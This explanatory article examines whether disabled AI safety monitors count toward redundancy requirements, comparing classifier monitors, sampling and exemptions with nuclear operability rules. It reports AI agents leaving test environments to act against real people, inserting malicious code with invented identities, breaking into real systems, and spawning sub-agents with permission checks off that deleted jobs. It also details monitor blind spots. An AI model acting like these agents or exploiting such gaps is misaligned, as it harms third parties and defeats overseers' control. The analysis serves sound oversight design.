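# Redundant safety monitoring in AI deployment, and whether disabled safeguards count toward required coverage

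## What a redundancy requirement asks for, and where disabled monitors make it unclear

Redundant safety monitoring means putting more than one monitor on an AI system, so that if one misses dangerous behaviour or breaks down, another can still catch it. A monitor is a person, device or program that watches a system and flags or stops dangerous behaviour. Nuclear plants have duplicate safety equipment for the same reason, and their regulators worked out decades ago how to treat a plant while one of the duplicates is under repair. AI developers now run monitors on their agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by running commands and using software tools), and a law, a contract or a company's own policy could require two monitors.

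Suppose such a rule reads: "An AI agent with access to live business systems must have two monitors." A company runs a coding agent with two monitors, A and B, either of which can stop a command before it runs. At 10 a.m. an engineer switches A off to install a better version, and the agent keeps working with only B watching it. A is back on at 2 p.m., and nothing bad happens in between. Did the company comply?

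The company's lawyer can argue that the company met the requirement at noon because it had two monitors, even though one was off. An auditor can just as easily argue that it didn't, because only one monitor was watching the agent. They disagree about whether "have" in the rule covers a monitor that is switched off. The lack of incidents during those four hours doesn't support either reading, since the rule requires monitors and includes no condition about incidents.

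### What monitors on AI systems do

Many safety monitors are classifiers, programs that sort what they receive into categories such as "safe" and "dangerous". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two that monitor Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The first, a probe, scans whatever the agent reads (files, web pages, the output of other programs) for text meant to hijack it. If the probe finds any, it adds a warning before the agent receives the material. The second classifier checks what the agent is about to do. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's own commentary so that the agent can't argue its way past the check. A fast first pass answers yes or no, and a slower pass reasons about whatever the first one flags. In Anthropic's test on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, the two passes together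 had a miss rate (the share of dangerous actions a monitor fails to flag) of 17%, which is a rough estimate given so few cases.

People can do the same job, but a human reviewer can be on duty and still catch very little. Before Anthropic introduced the output classifier, Claude Code by default asked the user to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one approval request per session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap may be narrower in ordinary use, because Anthropic makes the classifier and the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at stake. Still, the testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or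 more requests, which looks a lot like fatigue.

Other monitors review an agent's actions after they have run. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, describes the usual arrangement inside AI companies, in which separate AI models review transcripts of an agent's actions and flag suspicious ones, and human reviewers then examine the flagged actions and decide what to do.

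A blocking monitor can stop an action before it takes effect, while a detection-only monitor flags an action for review, often after it has happened. Claude Code's output classifier is a blocking monitor, and a model that reads the previous day's transcripts is detection-only. The difference matters more for agents than for chatbots. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, points out that agents act directly through digital tools, so a failure can immediately cause financial loss or break a critical process.

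Some monitors fall between the two. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one that reviews a long session as a whole, because steps that look harmless can add up to something the user never allowed. It can pause the session and alert the user, who then decides whether the work continues. Pausing prevents further steps but doesn't undo those the agent has already taken. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a monitor that collects records through a one-way channel the agent cannot reach. Some of its alerts would only prompt closer observation, while others would trigger a shutdown once conditions the evaluators set in advance are met.

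OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a chain of monitors. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (the small unit of text a model produces at each step) and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. For the most serious alerts, it pages its safety, security and research teams and expects them to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Even if everyone meets these targets, an agent could keep acting for about an hour after the concerning activity surfaces. An auditor could count the classifiers, the investigators and the people as three monitors, or count the whole chain as one, since the investigators only look at what the classifiers send them.

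The four-hour case is different if A can block commands and B can only detect them. With A off, the company would still learn about a dangerous command, but too late to stop it. A rule that requires only "two monitors" doesn't distinguish between blocking and detection. Its drafter has to name the function that needs protecting, such as "stopping dangerous commands before they run", and then determine which monitors can perform it. Below, A and B can both block commands.

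### Redundancy, failure and outage

Redundancy is having more than one means of performing a safety function, such as A and B, so that losing one does not end the function. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines it more strictly in its nuclear safety and security glossary, where any single component must be able to do the job "regardless of the state of operation or failure of any other". The phrase "state of operation" extends the requirement beyond broken components to those that are off. While A is off, it can't do the job if B fails, so there is no redundancy under the IAEA's definition until two o'clock.

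The single-failure criterion tests redundancy by requiring that the safety function survive the failure of any one component. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's design criteria for reactors define a single failure as an occurrence that makes a component unable to perform its safety function, and they treat several failures with one cause as a single failure. So A and B pass the test if they run on separate servers, but they fail if one server crash would stop both. They also fail between ten and two, even if a rule allows this gap, because only B is running and one fault in it would leave the agent with no monitor.

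A monitor is operable when it can perform its specified function now and everything it depends on is also working. NRC's *Clarification of the Term "Operable" as It Applies to Single Failure Criterion* (1980) gives a similar definition for reactor equipment. At noon, monitor A is installed but not operable. Monitor B would also be inoperable if its program were running but the link that carries the agent's commands to it were down.

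Coverage is the share of an AI system's traffic or running time that the required monitors watch. If the agent runs all day, every day, a four-hour gap in a 30-day month leaves A watching 716 hours out of 720, or 99.4% of running time. But if the agent issued a tenth of the month's commands during those four hours, A's coverage by traffic would be only 90%. An operator free to choose the measure could report the higher figure. Coverage can also fall short while every monitor is on. OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring, which concentrated on the workloads it considered riskiest, did not apply to all training and inference runs that used tools. GovAI recommends that companies publish the fraction of model outputs they monitor, broken down by type of deployment.

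A bypass means deliberately preventing an installed safeguard from working while the system it protects keeps running. Anthropic gives the example of a Claude Code setting that turns off every approval request and lets the agent act freely. The engineer's upgrade is also a bypass, however good the motive, because the agent kept working. Switching A off would not have been a bypass if the company had stopped the agent first.

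If the engineer logs that A will be out of service from ten until two, the upgrade also becomes a declared outage, a period in which the operator has recorded that a safeguard is out of service. The declaration doesn't itself protect the agent, but it lets other people see the gap and respond, perhaps by postponing the agent's riskier work until after two.

A standing exemption is a decision, with no end time, that a safeguard will not apply to certain users or traffic. For example, Anthropic lets Claude Code read files, and edit files inside the user's project, without sending those actions to the output classifier. It reserves the check for actions that could do more damage, and users can reverse edits with ordinary version-control software. The classifier can therefore run all year without a fault and never check an edit inside the project, so an auditor who looked only for outages would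 miss the exemption.

### Whether the disabled monitor counts, and whether the operator must supply a third

The argument over the four-hour case involves two separate questions. The first is whether A counts toward the required two monitors while it is off, and the second is whether the company must supply a third monitor, C, until A comes back. People tend to assume that if A doesn't count, the company is one short and must supply C, and that if the company doesn't have to supply C, A must still count.

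If monitor A counts while it is off, the company has its two required monitors and no one can demand a third. If A does not count, the drafter can still decide whether to require a third.

The NRC's criteria for American reactors can require a spare. The system that shuts a reactor down when something goes wrong must have enough redundancy that no single failure ends the protection. Separately, taking equipment out of service must not reduce redundancy below the required minimum, unless the reliability of the system "can be otherwise demonstrated". Under a similar AI rule with a minimum of two monitors, a company would need a third monitor, C, before taking A out of service, or evidence that B alone is reliable enough in the meantime.

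A drafter can also answer no to both questions, as in this wording: "Two operable monitors must watch the agent whenever it runs. An operator that takes one monitor out of service and records the outage need not replace it for up to eight hours." Under this text, A does not count at noon because it is not operable. The company still does not have to add a third monitor right away, because the second sentence temporarily lifts that duty. Some electricity-grid standards excuse outages in a similar way.

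Whether A counts while it is off matters even if the company currently has nothing more to do either way, because B could crash. If A counts while it is off, B presumably counts while it is broken, and the company is still credited with two monitors although nothing is watching the agent. If A doesn't count, the crash reduces the number of operable monitors from one to zero, and the permission to run one short doesn't cover running with none.

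### Three ways to count

Under an installed count, every installed monitor counts toward the requirement, whether it is on or off, so the company complied. The best reason for this rule is that it leaves operators no excuse for putting off repairs and upgrades, since taking a monitor down never risks a violation.

An operable count includes only the monitors that are working at that moment. By this count, the company had one monitor for four hours and broke the rule, unless it supplied C or stopped the agent. The best reason to count this way is that a monitor that is off cannot flag or stop anything, so including it would credit the operator with protection that isn't in place.

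An operable count with excused outages also leaves A out of the total, but it does not require the missing redundancy during a declared outage, usually up to a time limit. The company complied if it recorded the outage and four hours was within the limit. The best reason to excuse outages is that every monitor needs maintenance at some point, and a short, recorded exception allows for this without counting a disabled monitor as working. The NRC described its own version for reactor equipment as a "temporary relaxation" of the single-failure criterion, and applied it to both breakdowns and maintenance.

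Small changes to the case make the three rules' results differ even more. In the table below, the company has no third monitor, and the excuse is the eight-hour one quoted above.

| What happens | Installed count | Operable count | Operable count with excused outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is off for four hours, and the company records it | Complies | Violation | Complies |
| A is off for four hours, and nobody records it | Complies | Violation | Violation |
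| A is off for four months, and the company records it | Complies | Violation | Violation after eight hours |
| A is off, and B crashes at noon | Complies | Violation | Violation from noon |
| The company stops the agent during the upgrade | Complies | Complies | Complies |

The row for the four-month outage is the hardest for a defender of the installed count, who would probably answer that a separate maintenance rule should deal with neglected monitors. A defender of the plain operable count can point to the last row, since a company without a third monitor can always stop the agent. But stopping an agent that serves customers around the clock interrupts service, and a company that has to do this for every upgrade may keep running the old version of A.

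The rule for excused outages also has a gap that the table does not show. It limits each outage to eight hours but does not limit the number of outages. A company could switch A off for eight hours every working day, record each outage and still comply.

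## How AI monitors come to be switched off

A monitor might be off for reasons other than an upgrade. Evaluators switch monitors off to find out what a model can do without them. AI companies exempt some customers from monitors that would block their legitimate work. Sometimes an employee sets a switch for one purpose, and it turns off far more than anyone intended.

One rule won't suit all these cases. An eight-hour limit makes sense for an upgrade, but a customer's exemption has no end date, and an operator can't declare an outage it doesn't know about. It helps to sort the cases by what would restore the monitor.

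| Kind | Why the monitor is off | What brings it back | Who knows it is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test condition | The test measures what the model does without it | The end of the test | The tester, and usually the developer |
| Standing exemption | It would get in the way of use the operator wants to allow | A new decision by the operator | The operator and often the exempt user |
| Temporary outage | Someone is repairing or upgrading it, or it has a fault | The end of the work | The operator, once someone notices |
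| Switch that reached too far | Someone meant to turn off something else, or to turn it off somewhere else | Discovery | Possibly nobody |

### Test conditions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent attempts a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran the exercise 122 times across seven models. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block work such as writing malware. It did both to find out what the models could do for a capable attacker. With the classifiers on, a model that could solve the challenge might have appeared unable to.

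Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in 10 of the runs left the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the actions.

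The missing classifiers help explain why nothing blocked the agents, but they don't explain why the agents tried. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, and the other five models never did in 44 runs. AISI tested all of them under the same permissive conditions, so the missing classifiers can't account for the difference between models. (The 21% is a shaky figure. Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by one agent, and some later agents found and reused what an earlier one had left online.)

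AISI attributes the agents' behaviour partly to the task, a hard challenge they kept trying to solve after the obvious routes failed. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, although other agents misbehaved with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet or to leave real people alone. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that AISI's longer technical report includes the disabled safeguards among five possible contributing factors.

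The classifiers would probably have stopped some of the 19 actions, since they are built to detect malicious code. It is less clear that they would have caught invented identities or misleading messages to a maintainer. Without matching runs in which the classifiers were on, nobody can say how many of the actions they would have stopped.

With the classifiers off, AISI still had its general security monitoring, which could detect problems but not block them. On the morning of 28 July it flagged unusual data leaving a test system, up to three days after the first unsanctioned action. AISI's staff then stopped every run within an hour. AISI acknowledges that a monitor built to watch the evaluation as it ran could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. It also admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and was too slow to reconsider that decision.

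Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during evaluations. The evaluators had switched off the cyber safeguards on purpose. An outside company ran the test environment, which was supposed to keep the models off the internet, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic concedes that it had largely relied on this one layer of defence. The single-failure criterion is meant to rule out this arrangement, because with the classifiers off, one mistake in the environment was enough to let the models reach real systems.

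Reviewing the records afterwards was an imperfect substitute for watching at the time. Anthropic found the three incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, but a later assessment (Anthropic, 2026) found a fourth, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed.

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow certain practices. By default, the test environment should have no internet access, and the tester should verify this before every evaluation. The prompt should state what is off limits. A monitor that is given the same limits should run throughout, and if the model crosses them, it should alert a person and end the exercise. For the two questions about monitor A, this means that the disabled classifier doesn't count and that the tester has to supply a substitute. The substitute is arguably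 better suited, because a classifier that looks for hacking would go off constantly during a hacking exercise, while this monitor only needs to detect when the agent goes outside the exercise's limits.

The agents in this test reached a real project and real people, which is a reason not to exempt tests from the rule altogether. A drafter might still prefer to exempt them, since AISI stresses that the public can't get these models in this configuration. A rule for any agent with access to live systems would cover such a test whatever its operator calls it. Pure simulations would fall outside the rule, though they can still be informative. In one that AISI reported in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

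### Standing exemptions

A safety classifier can't always tell a dangerous request from a legitimate one, so developers exempt some users whose work it would block. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists real-time classifiers among the company's protections against chemical and biological weapons, along with manual vetting of users exempt from those classifiers. In cybersecurity, Anthropic gives models with reduced safeguards to outside evaluators and some early-access partners so they can test the models accurately or do defensive work.

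The exemption can cover a whole product. The ai.rud.is security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Fable 5 has broader blocking classifiers than Mythos 5, which is available by invitation through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing critical software. An auditor asking which monitors "the model" has would therefore get a different answer for each product.

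For exempt users, vetting replaces the classifier. Vetting checks who someone is before access begins, while a classifier checks each request, including those that a trusted user sends by mistake or that someone else sends from a stolen account. So vetting can justify an exemption, but it isn't a monitor and shouldn't count toward a rule that requires two.

Agents make this harder, because an agent reads web pages and files that its vetted user didn't write. If one of them contains text that hijacks the agent, the attacker benefits from the user's exemption. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that this would meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. One of its arguments, as reported by ai.rud.is, is that anyone who could reliably hijack exempt agents could also hijack ordinary ones to get free computing, which would be easier and immediately profitable, and no large operation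 of that kind has come to light. This offers some reassurance about large-scale crime, but less about a single attacker with one target, who wouldn't need a reliable method.

Some customers have a different exemption, under which Anthropic retains none of their data. A blocking classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but nobody can later look for patterns across requests. Anthropic says it has seen attackers use compromised accounts or keys against the customers who owned them, and that it caught several only by looking across many requests over time. It now plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days. This matters to drafters because a data-retention agreement can disable a detection-only monitor without mentioning monitoring.

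Sampling also exempts traffic from monitoring, although companies rarely describe it that way. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a long commentary that quotes the August document, Anthropic's main review of its staff's AI use happens after the fact. One monitor reads all the extended reasoning that most employees' agents produce in the most common agent software. Another, which also reads the instructions the agent received, samples 25% of the potentially consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use.

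At a 0.2% sampling rate, the monitor skips 998 of every 1,000 items. If Anthropic draws the sample at random, an agent that takes one dangerous action has a 0.2% chance of having it reviewed. If the agent takes a hundred, the chance that the monitor reads at least one is about 18% (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰). Sampling at this rate can reveal a behavior that recurs across a lot of traffic, but it is nearly useless against a single disastrous command. A rule that only counts operable monitors would still count this one, so the rule also needs to specify how much traffic each monitor must cover.

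Anthropic also leaves some traffic out of this review, including some non-coding use and any step in which the agent doesn't use a tool, on the reasoning that an agent can't do much damage when it only produces text. thezvi objects that a company should never leave any traffic completely unchecked, and would rather it review a small random sample of everything. That seems to me the right rule, because a small sample would take little work to review and would at least show whether the assumption behind the exemption still holds.

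Engineers were switching off backup safety systems before AI agents existed. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with built-in automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its own automated system was driving, partly so that the two systems wouldn't issue conflicting commands. Some months earlier, Uber had also reduced the number of human operators in each test car from two to one, and the operator in this car was looking at her phone instead of watching the road.

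The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber had removed a layer of redundancy by disabling Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing what it did. It made a similar finding about Uber's removal of the second operator. A count of installed safeguards would still have included the emergency braking on the night of the crash. The braking would even have worked if an inspector had tested it while driving the car manually, because Uber disabled it only while the automated system was driving. Uber later put the second operator back and kept Volvo's braking active during automated driving.

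### Temporary outages

Published examples of the ordinary case, in which someone takes a monitor down for a few hours and then restores it, are hard to find. The nearest in Anthropic's August report is a bug in a safeguard that paraphrases some of the text a model produces between actions, so that competitors can't train their own models on the original. For a few days after Fable 5's launch, the bug made the safeguard less effective on one of the services through which customers reach the model. However, this safeguard wasn't a monitor, and nobody had planned to weaken it.

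Besides the samples described above, Anthropic's internal review samples 0.02% of all traffic. Anthropic acknowledges that this extra coverage "is not consistent", which makes it closer to an intermittent monitor. Calculating its coverage over a year would require knowing when it was running.

Examples are scarce, probably more because companies don't publish them than because outages are rare. A company has little reason to announce a four-hour gap in which nothing went wrong, so outsiders can't tell how often monitors go down or for how long. A rule that excuses declared outages would also create records of them, which would be useful if operators had to show them to somebody.

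The alternative is to stop the system while the monitor is missing, as Anthropic did after the July incidents. It paused external cyber evaluations of its pre-release models, and briefly paused its own, while it built better protections. These include a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

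Anthropic also paused for several weeks its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, simulated settings where a model practises tasks and learns from its score. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August with a similar classifier in place. Some environments were still waiting for human review, and others for an updated classifier. A company can evidently stop work for weeks when it considers the missing monitor important enough, at least if no customers depend on that work.

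### Switches that reached too far

AI developers pay contractors to converse with their models and rate the answers, and use the results in training. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers against biological weapons did not run on any traffic from the platforms used for this work. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which takes its figures from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

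The cause was a flag, a setting sent with a request that changes how the software handles it. Anthropic had meant this flag only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so the system kept no record of what the classifiers would have flagged and passed nothing to reviewers. If it had turned off only the blocking, the classifiers would have become detection-only monitors, and a reviewer might have wondered within days why nobody was stopping these conversations. The gap lasted eleven months because one switch controlled both functions, a weakness that software monitors are prone to.

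The contractors ended up with the same freedom as users whom Anthropic deliberately exempts, but without the same vetting. Outside vendors had screened them, and Anthropic says many of those vendors couldn't have kept out even the less sophisticated attackers it plans for. Nobody asked who would receive this exemption, as someone would have had to if it had required approval.

After learning of the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5, one of its own models, read every message people had sent through the platforms in that period and flag harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure. Another 378 came from red-teaming, in which contractors try to provoke bad behaviour so that the developer can fix it. Staff read all of the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts.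 They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations covered material that could serve both harmful and legitimate purposes.

The review is fairly good evidence that nothing terrible happened, and Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. But the review can't find what Sonnet 5 missed, and staff read fewer than a tenth of the red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic also says that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. The review was possible only because the flag hadn't also stopped Anthropic from storing the conversations.

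Anthropic's reassurance also rests on the argument that meaningful help with building a weapon would take weeks of sustained interaction, while most of these conversations were short. But 133 million exchanges among 50,000 people averages about 2,660 each, so a contractor could have returned to a subject many times in separate short conversations. thezvi also questions the premise, since someone stuck on a single step might need only one good answer.

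Anthropic's February report had described the classifiers as a current protection while the gap was still open, and it rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". The August report revises the February rating to "low" and explains that the earlier assessment had not considered the human feedback platforms at all. In effect, the February report used an installed count. The classifiers existed and worked on other traffic, and the authors had no reason to suspect that they were off somewhere else. (Anthropic also raised its rating for the risk of misaligned behaviour by its models from "very low" to "low". As Axios explains in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), that change was a response to the recent cybersecurity incidents.)

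Requiring regular checks that the classifiers respond on each platform could have helped with this gap. A time limit would not have, because nobody was tracking how long the gap lasted. Anthropic says the discovery makes it more likely that similar problems exist elsewhere.

A smaller incident at Anthropic involved both an exemption from monitoring and an inherited setting, according to ai.rud.is's summary of the company's account. An employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor covered with its automated review gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions that nobody had revisited caused the agent to start more agents with their permission checks turned off. The automated review did not cover the new agents either. People found out when one of them deleted a large number of other jobs running on the cluster.

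Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. The company can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record. The permission checks could have stopped the deletion, and the offline review could have shown afterwards why it happened. But someone had left the employee's work out of the review, and someone else, for an unrelated reason, had written instructions that skipped the checks, perhaps for a task where this was harmless. Neither needed to know about the other's decision. A company that approves each exemption separately can end up with no monitors on its most sensitive systems, even if every approval looks reasonable by itself.

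Anthropic says blocking controls now in place would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the permission checks. When it published the August report, its offline review still didn't cover every employee or all use of the sensitive clusters. By 31 August it had extended the review to most other internal use of its frontier agents, and it was building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. An auditor would want to know which agents are still outside the review, who decided to leave them out, and whether any of them can reach the sensitive clusters.

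## Deciding whether a monitor counts as operable: the nuclear rule

A count of operable monitors should exclude safeguards that exist but aren't working, like Anthropic's classifiers on the contractor platforms. An auditor can exclude them only if the rule defines "operable" precisely. American nuclear regulators have been working on that definition for decades.

In April 1980 the NRC wrote to every company licensed to run a power reactor because some seemed to have misunderstood the word "operable". Generic Letter 80-30 explains how a plant that must be able to survive any single failure can keep running while one of its two emergency pumps is dismantled. The plant's technical specifications, which are operating rules in its licence, allow this. Many of these rules are limiting conditions for operation, which specify the equipment that must be operable while the reactor runs, the steps the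 operator must take if some of it isn't, and the time allowed for each step.

### What "operable" requires

Under the letter's definition, equipment is operable only if the things it depends on also work, including instruments, controls, electrical power, cooling water and lubrication. NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications STS Section 1, Operability* (1986), guidance for the agency's inspectors, applies this even where the supporting equipment has no requirement of its own. A pump that lacks the cooling water it needs is therefore inoperable, even if no rule mentions the cooling water.

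The definition also limits which substitutes count. Schwencer (1984), in *Bypassed and Inoperable Status Indication for Nuclear Power Plant Safety Systems*, discussed a diesel generator at the River Bend plant in Louisiana that was cooled by a safety-grade water system. With that system out of service, the plant's ordinary water supply might have cooled the generator just as well. Schwencer, who headed one of the NRC's licensing branches, still treated the generator as inoperable, because the plant's safety analysis does not rely on ordinary equipment in an accident. He agreed that the control room should distinguish a degraded generator from one that couldn't run at all.

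Monitor A depends on more than the link that carries the agent's commands. It also needs permission to block those commands and, if its job includes raising alerts, someone to receive them. An auditor should be reluctant to count A if it depends on a service that the agent could switch off, since a misbehaving agent might do so.

The NRC preserves the single-failure criterion mainly by requiring every redundant component to be operable. If a plant has two pumps and needs only one, the limiting condition for operation still requires both to be operable, so the operator may not leave the second pump broken.

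The number of working safeguards a plant needs can depend on what it is doing. NRC notes that some operating modes require only one of two redundant systems. A plant can sometimes also reduce its output to match the safeguards it has left. NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants*, the 2021 template for one common type of reactor, gives sample figures in which each steam generator should have five working safety valves. With three, the reactor may run at no more than 46% of full power, and with two, at no more than 28%. An AI rule could similarly require two monitors for an agent that can change live systems, and let it continue with one if the company restricts it to reading files.

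### The time limit

When a required component stops being operable, the operator has a fixed period, the out-of-service time, to restore it. If the period runs out, the operator must put the reactor in a safe condition. This period is the letter's "temporary relaxation of the single failure criterion". The nuclear rule therefore counts only operable components toward the requirement, but allows a shortfall for a limited time.

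The letter treats failure and planned maintenance alike. A pump taken apart for maintenance can't run, just like a broken one, and the plant depends on the other pump in both cases. A breakdown can be riskier than maintenance, because the operator can't choose a quiet time for it and the second pump may have the same fault. That is a good reason to inspect the second pump after a breakdown, but the first pump is unavailable either way.

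An operator who plans to take a component out of service can check the rest of the plant first. The NRC asked plants to review their logs before taking any component out of service, and promptly after finding one inoperable. Otherwise, a maintenance crew could shut down the second pump without knowing that the first had failed.

Most limiting conditions deal with a single missing component, because the NRC couldn't write a separate rule for every combination of outages. A general rule, specification 3.0.3, covers the rest. One of the letter's examples is containment spray, which sprays water inside the building around the reactor to lower the pressure after an accident. The plant must have two operable spray systems. If one is out, the operator has a set time to restore it.

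If both are out, the operator has no repair period. The reactor must reach hot standby within 1 hour, with the chain reaction stopped but the coolant still at 350°F (177°C) or more. It must reach hot shutdown, with the coolant below that temperature, within the next 6 hours, and cold shutdown, at 200°F (93°C) or less, within another 30 hours. The operator can stop this sequence only by restoring enough equipment to meet the rules again.

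By contrast, a plant that lost one of its two emergency diesel generators had 72 hours to restore it under the letter's model specifications. The difference makes sense because the remaining generator can still supply emergency power, while a plant with no working spray system has lost the spray function entirely.

The 2021 template gives operators more time for the early steps. They have 1 hour to begin, and must reach hot standby within 7 hours of the start, hot shutdown within 13 and cold shutdown within 37. The deadline for cold shutdown hasn't changed, since the earlier limits of 1, 6 and 30 hours also add up to 37. A reactor can't cool down instantly, and it needs some of its safety equipment even after the chain reaction stops. But a company can usually stop an AI agent in seconds, so there is little reason for an AI rule to allow hours of operation with no monitor.

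An operator could try to stretch the limit by overlapping outages. Suppose the limit is 72 hours, pump A fails at hour 0, pump B fails at hour 60, and A is working again at hour 66. The shutdown rule applies from hour 60 to hour 66, while both pumps are out. After that, B's 72 hours would run until hour 132, but the NRC caps the total at the original limit plus 24 hours, so the operator must restore B by hour 96. The cap applies only to overlapping outages, so if A returns to service before B goes out, B gets a full 72 hours.

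The template also restricts starting up during an outage. If the reactor is already running, the operator may use the repair period. But the operator generally can't start the reactor with required equipment out of service unless the rules allow unlimited operation in that state, the operator first assesses and manages the risk, or a specific exception applies. Under the same rule, an AI company could finish a job that was under way when A went offline, but would need a separate justification to launch new agents before A was restored.

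### When the clock starts

The repair period normally begins when a senior operator determines that the plant no longer meets a limiting condition. This is fair to an operator who couldn't have known sooner, but it lets an undiscovered failure last for months without breaking the time limit. The eleven-month gap at Anthropic was an undiscovered failure of this kind.

Nuclear plants use required tests to decide whether a component counts as operable. A component that fails its test isn't operable, and one with an overdue test generally isn't either. The NRC lets operators extend the interval between tests by 25%. If an operator discovers a missed test, it may take 24 hours or another full interval, whichever is longer, to carry it out. The operator must have good reason to expect the equipment to pass, and must assess the risk of any delay beyond 24 hours.

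Tests like these could have caught Anthropic's gap, but only if someone had put the contractor platforms on the list of places to test.

### Equipment with one power supply missing

Under the 1980 definition of "operable", a pump needed both its normal power from the grid and its emergency power from a diesel generator. If one generator failed, every pump and valve it backed up counted as inoperable, although all of them could still run on grid power. Each had its own time limit for being inoperable, and the plant would have to shut down when the shortest limit expired, even if the generator's own limit of 72 hours had not.

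Specification 3.0.5 solved this by letting the operator consider such equipment operable if its other power source and all the redundant equipment worked. The operator then had to meet only the generator's time limit. Suppose generator A is out and pump A is running on grid power. If pump B and its power supplies work, the plant has 72 hours to restore the generator. If pump B is broken, pump A no longer counts as operable, and the operator must bring the reactor to hot standby within an hour. In the reverse case, a plant that lost both of its grid connections had 24 hours to restore one, as long as both generators and all the equipment they supplied were working.

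This is the closest the 1980 rule comes to counting something impaired, but it is weak support for the installed count. Pump A could still pump after losing one of its two power sources, whereas monitor A can't check anything during its upgrade. A fairer comparison would be a monitor that works normally on its main server while its backup server is down. Even then, the nuclear rule would count that monitor only if the other one was fully working.

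The NRC has since replaced this arrangement. The definition now requires normal *or* emergency power, so a pump with one working source is operable without special treatment. Operators now check the redundant equipment as a separate step. If generator A is out and pump B is also inoperable, the operator has 4 hours from discovering the combination to declare pump A inoperable too.

A missing support system, such as cooling water, sometimes makes other equipment inoperable. Under the current specification 3.0.6, the operator usually has to meet only the support system's time limit, but must also evaluate whether the plant has lost a safety function. If it has, the operator must follow the rules for that loss.

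The number 3.0.5 now belongs to a different rule, which lets an operator put inoperable equipment back into service solely to test it or other equipment. Such a rule is useful for software. An engineer who finishes upgrading monitor A could switch it on to test it, but A wouldn't count as operable until it passed.

The exceptions have arguably grown. For example, if a physical barrier that protects a safety system is missing, the operator may treat the system as meeting its requirement for up to 30 days, provided that the operator assesses the risk and at least one redundant part of the system still works with its barriers in place. This exception covers only the protection around the equipment, so a pump that can't run still doesn't count toward the requirement.

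### How long a plant can run without its monitors

Some safety equipment only monitors a reactor, unlike pumps and generators, which act on it. After an accident, operators need to know the water level in the reactor vessel and the radiation inside the containment building, among other things. The 2021 template generally requires two channels for each measurement. A channel is a sensor and the equipment that carries its signal to the control room.

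If one channel is out, the operator has 30 days to restore it, and if both are out, 7 days to restore one of them. These time limits run separately for each type of measurement. If the one channel is still out after 30 days, the operator must follow a separate reporting provision but doesn't have to shut down. If both are still out after 7 days, for most types of measurement the operator must shut down, reaching hot standby within 6 hours and hot shutdown within 12. For vessel water level and high-range containment radiation, the operator only has to follow the reporting provision.

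Instruments that trigger a safety action have much shorter limits. For example, one group of sensors starts the emergency diesel generators when it detects a loss of power. Each electrical bus (a shared conductor that feeds many devices) typically has three of these sensor channels. If one channel is out, the operator has about 6 hours to "place it in trip", which means setting it as though it had already detected a loss of power. If two or more are out, the operator has 1 hour to restore all but one.

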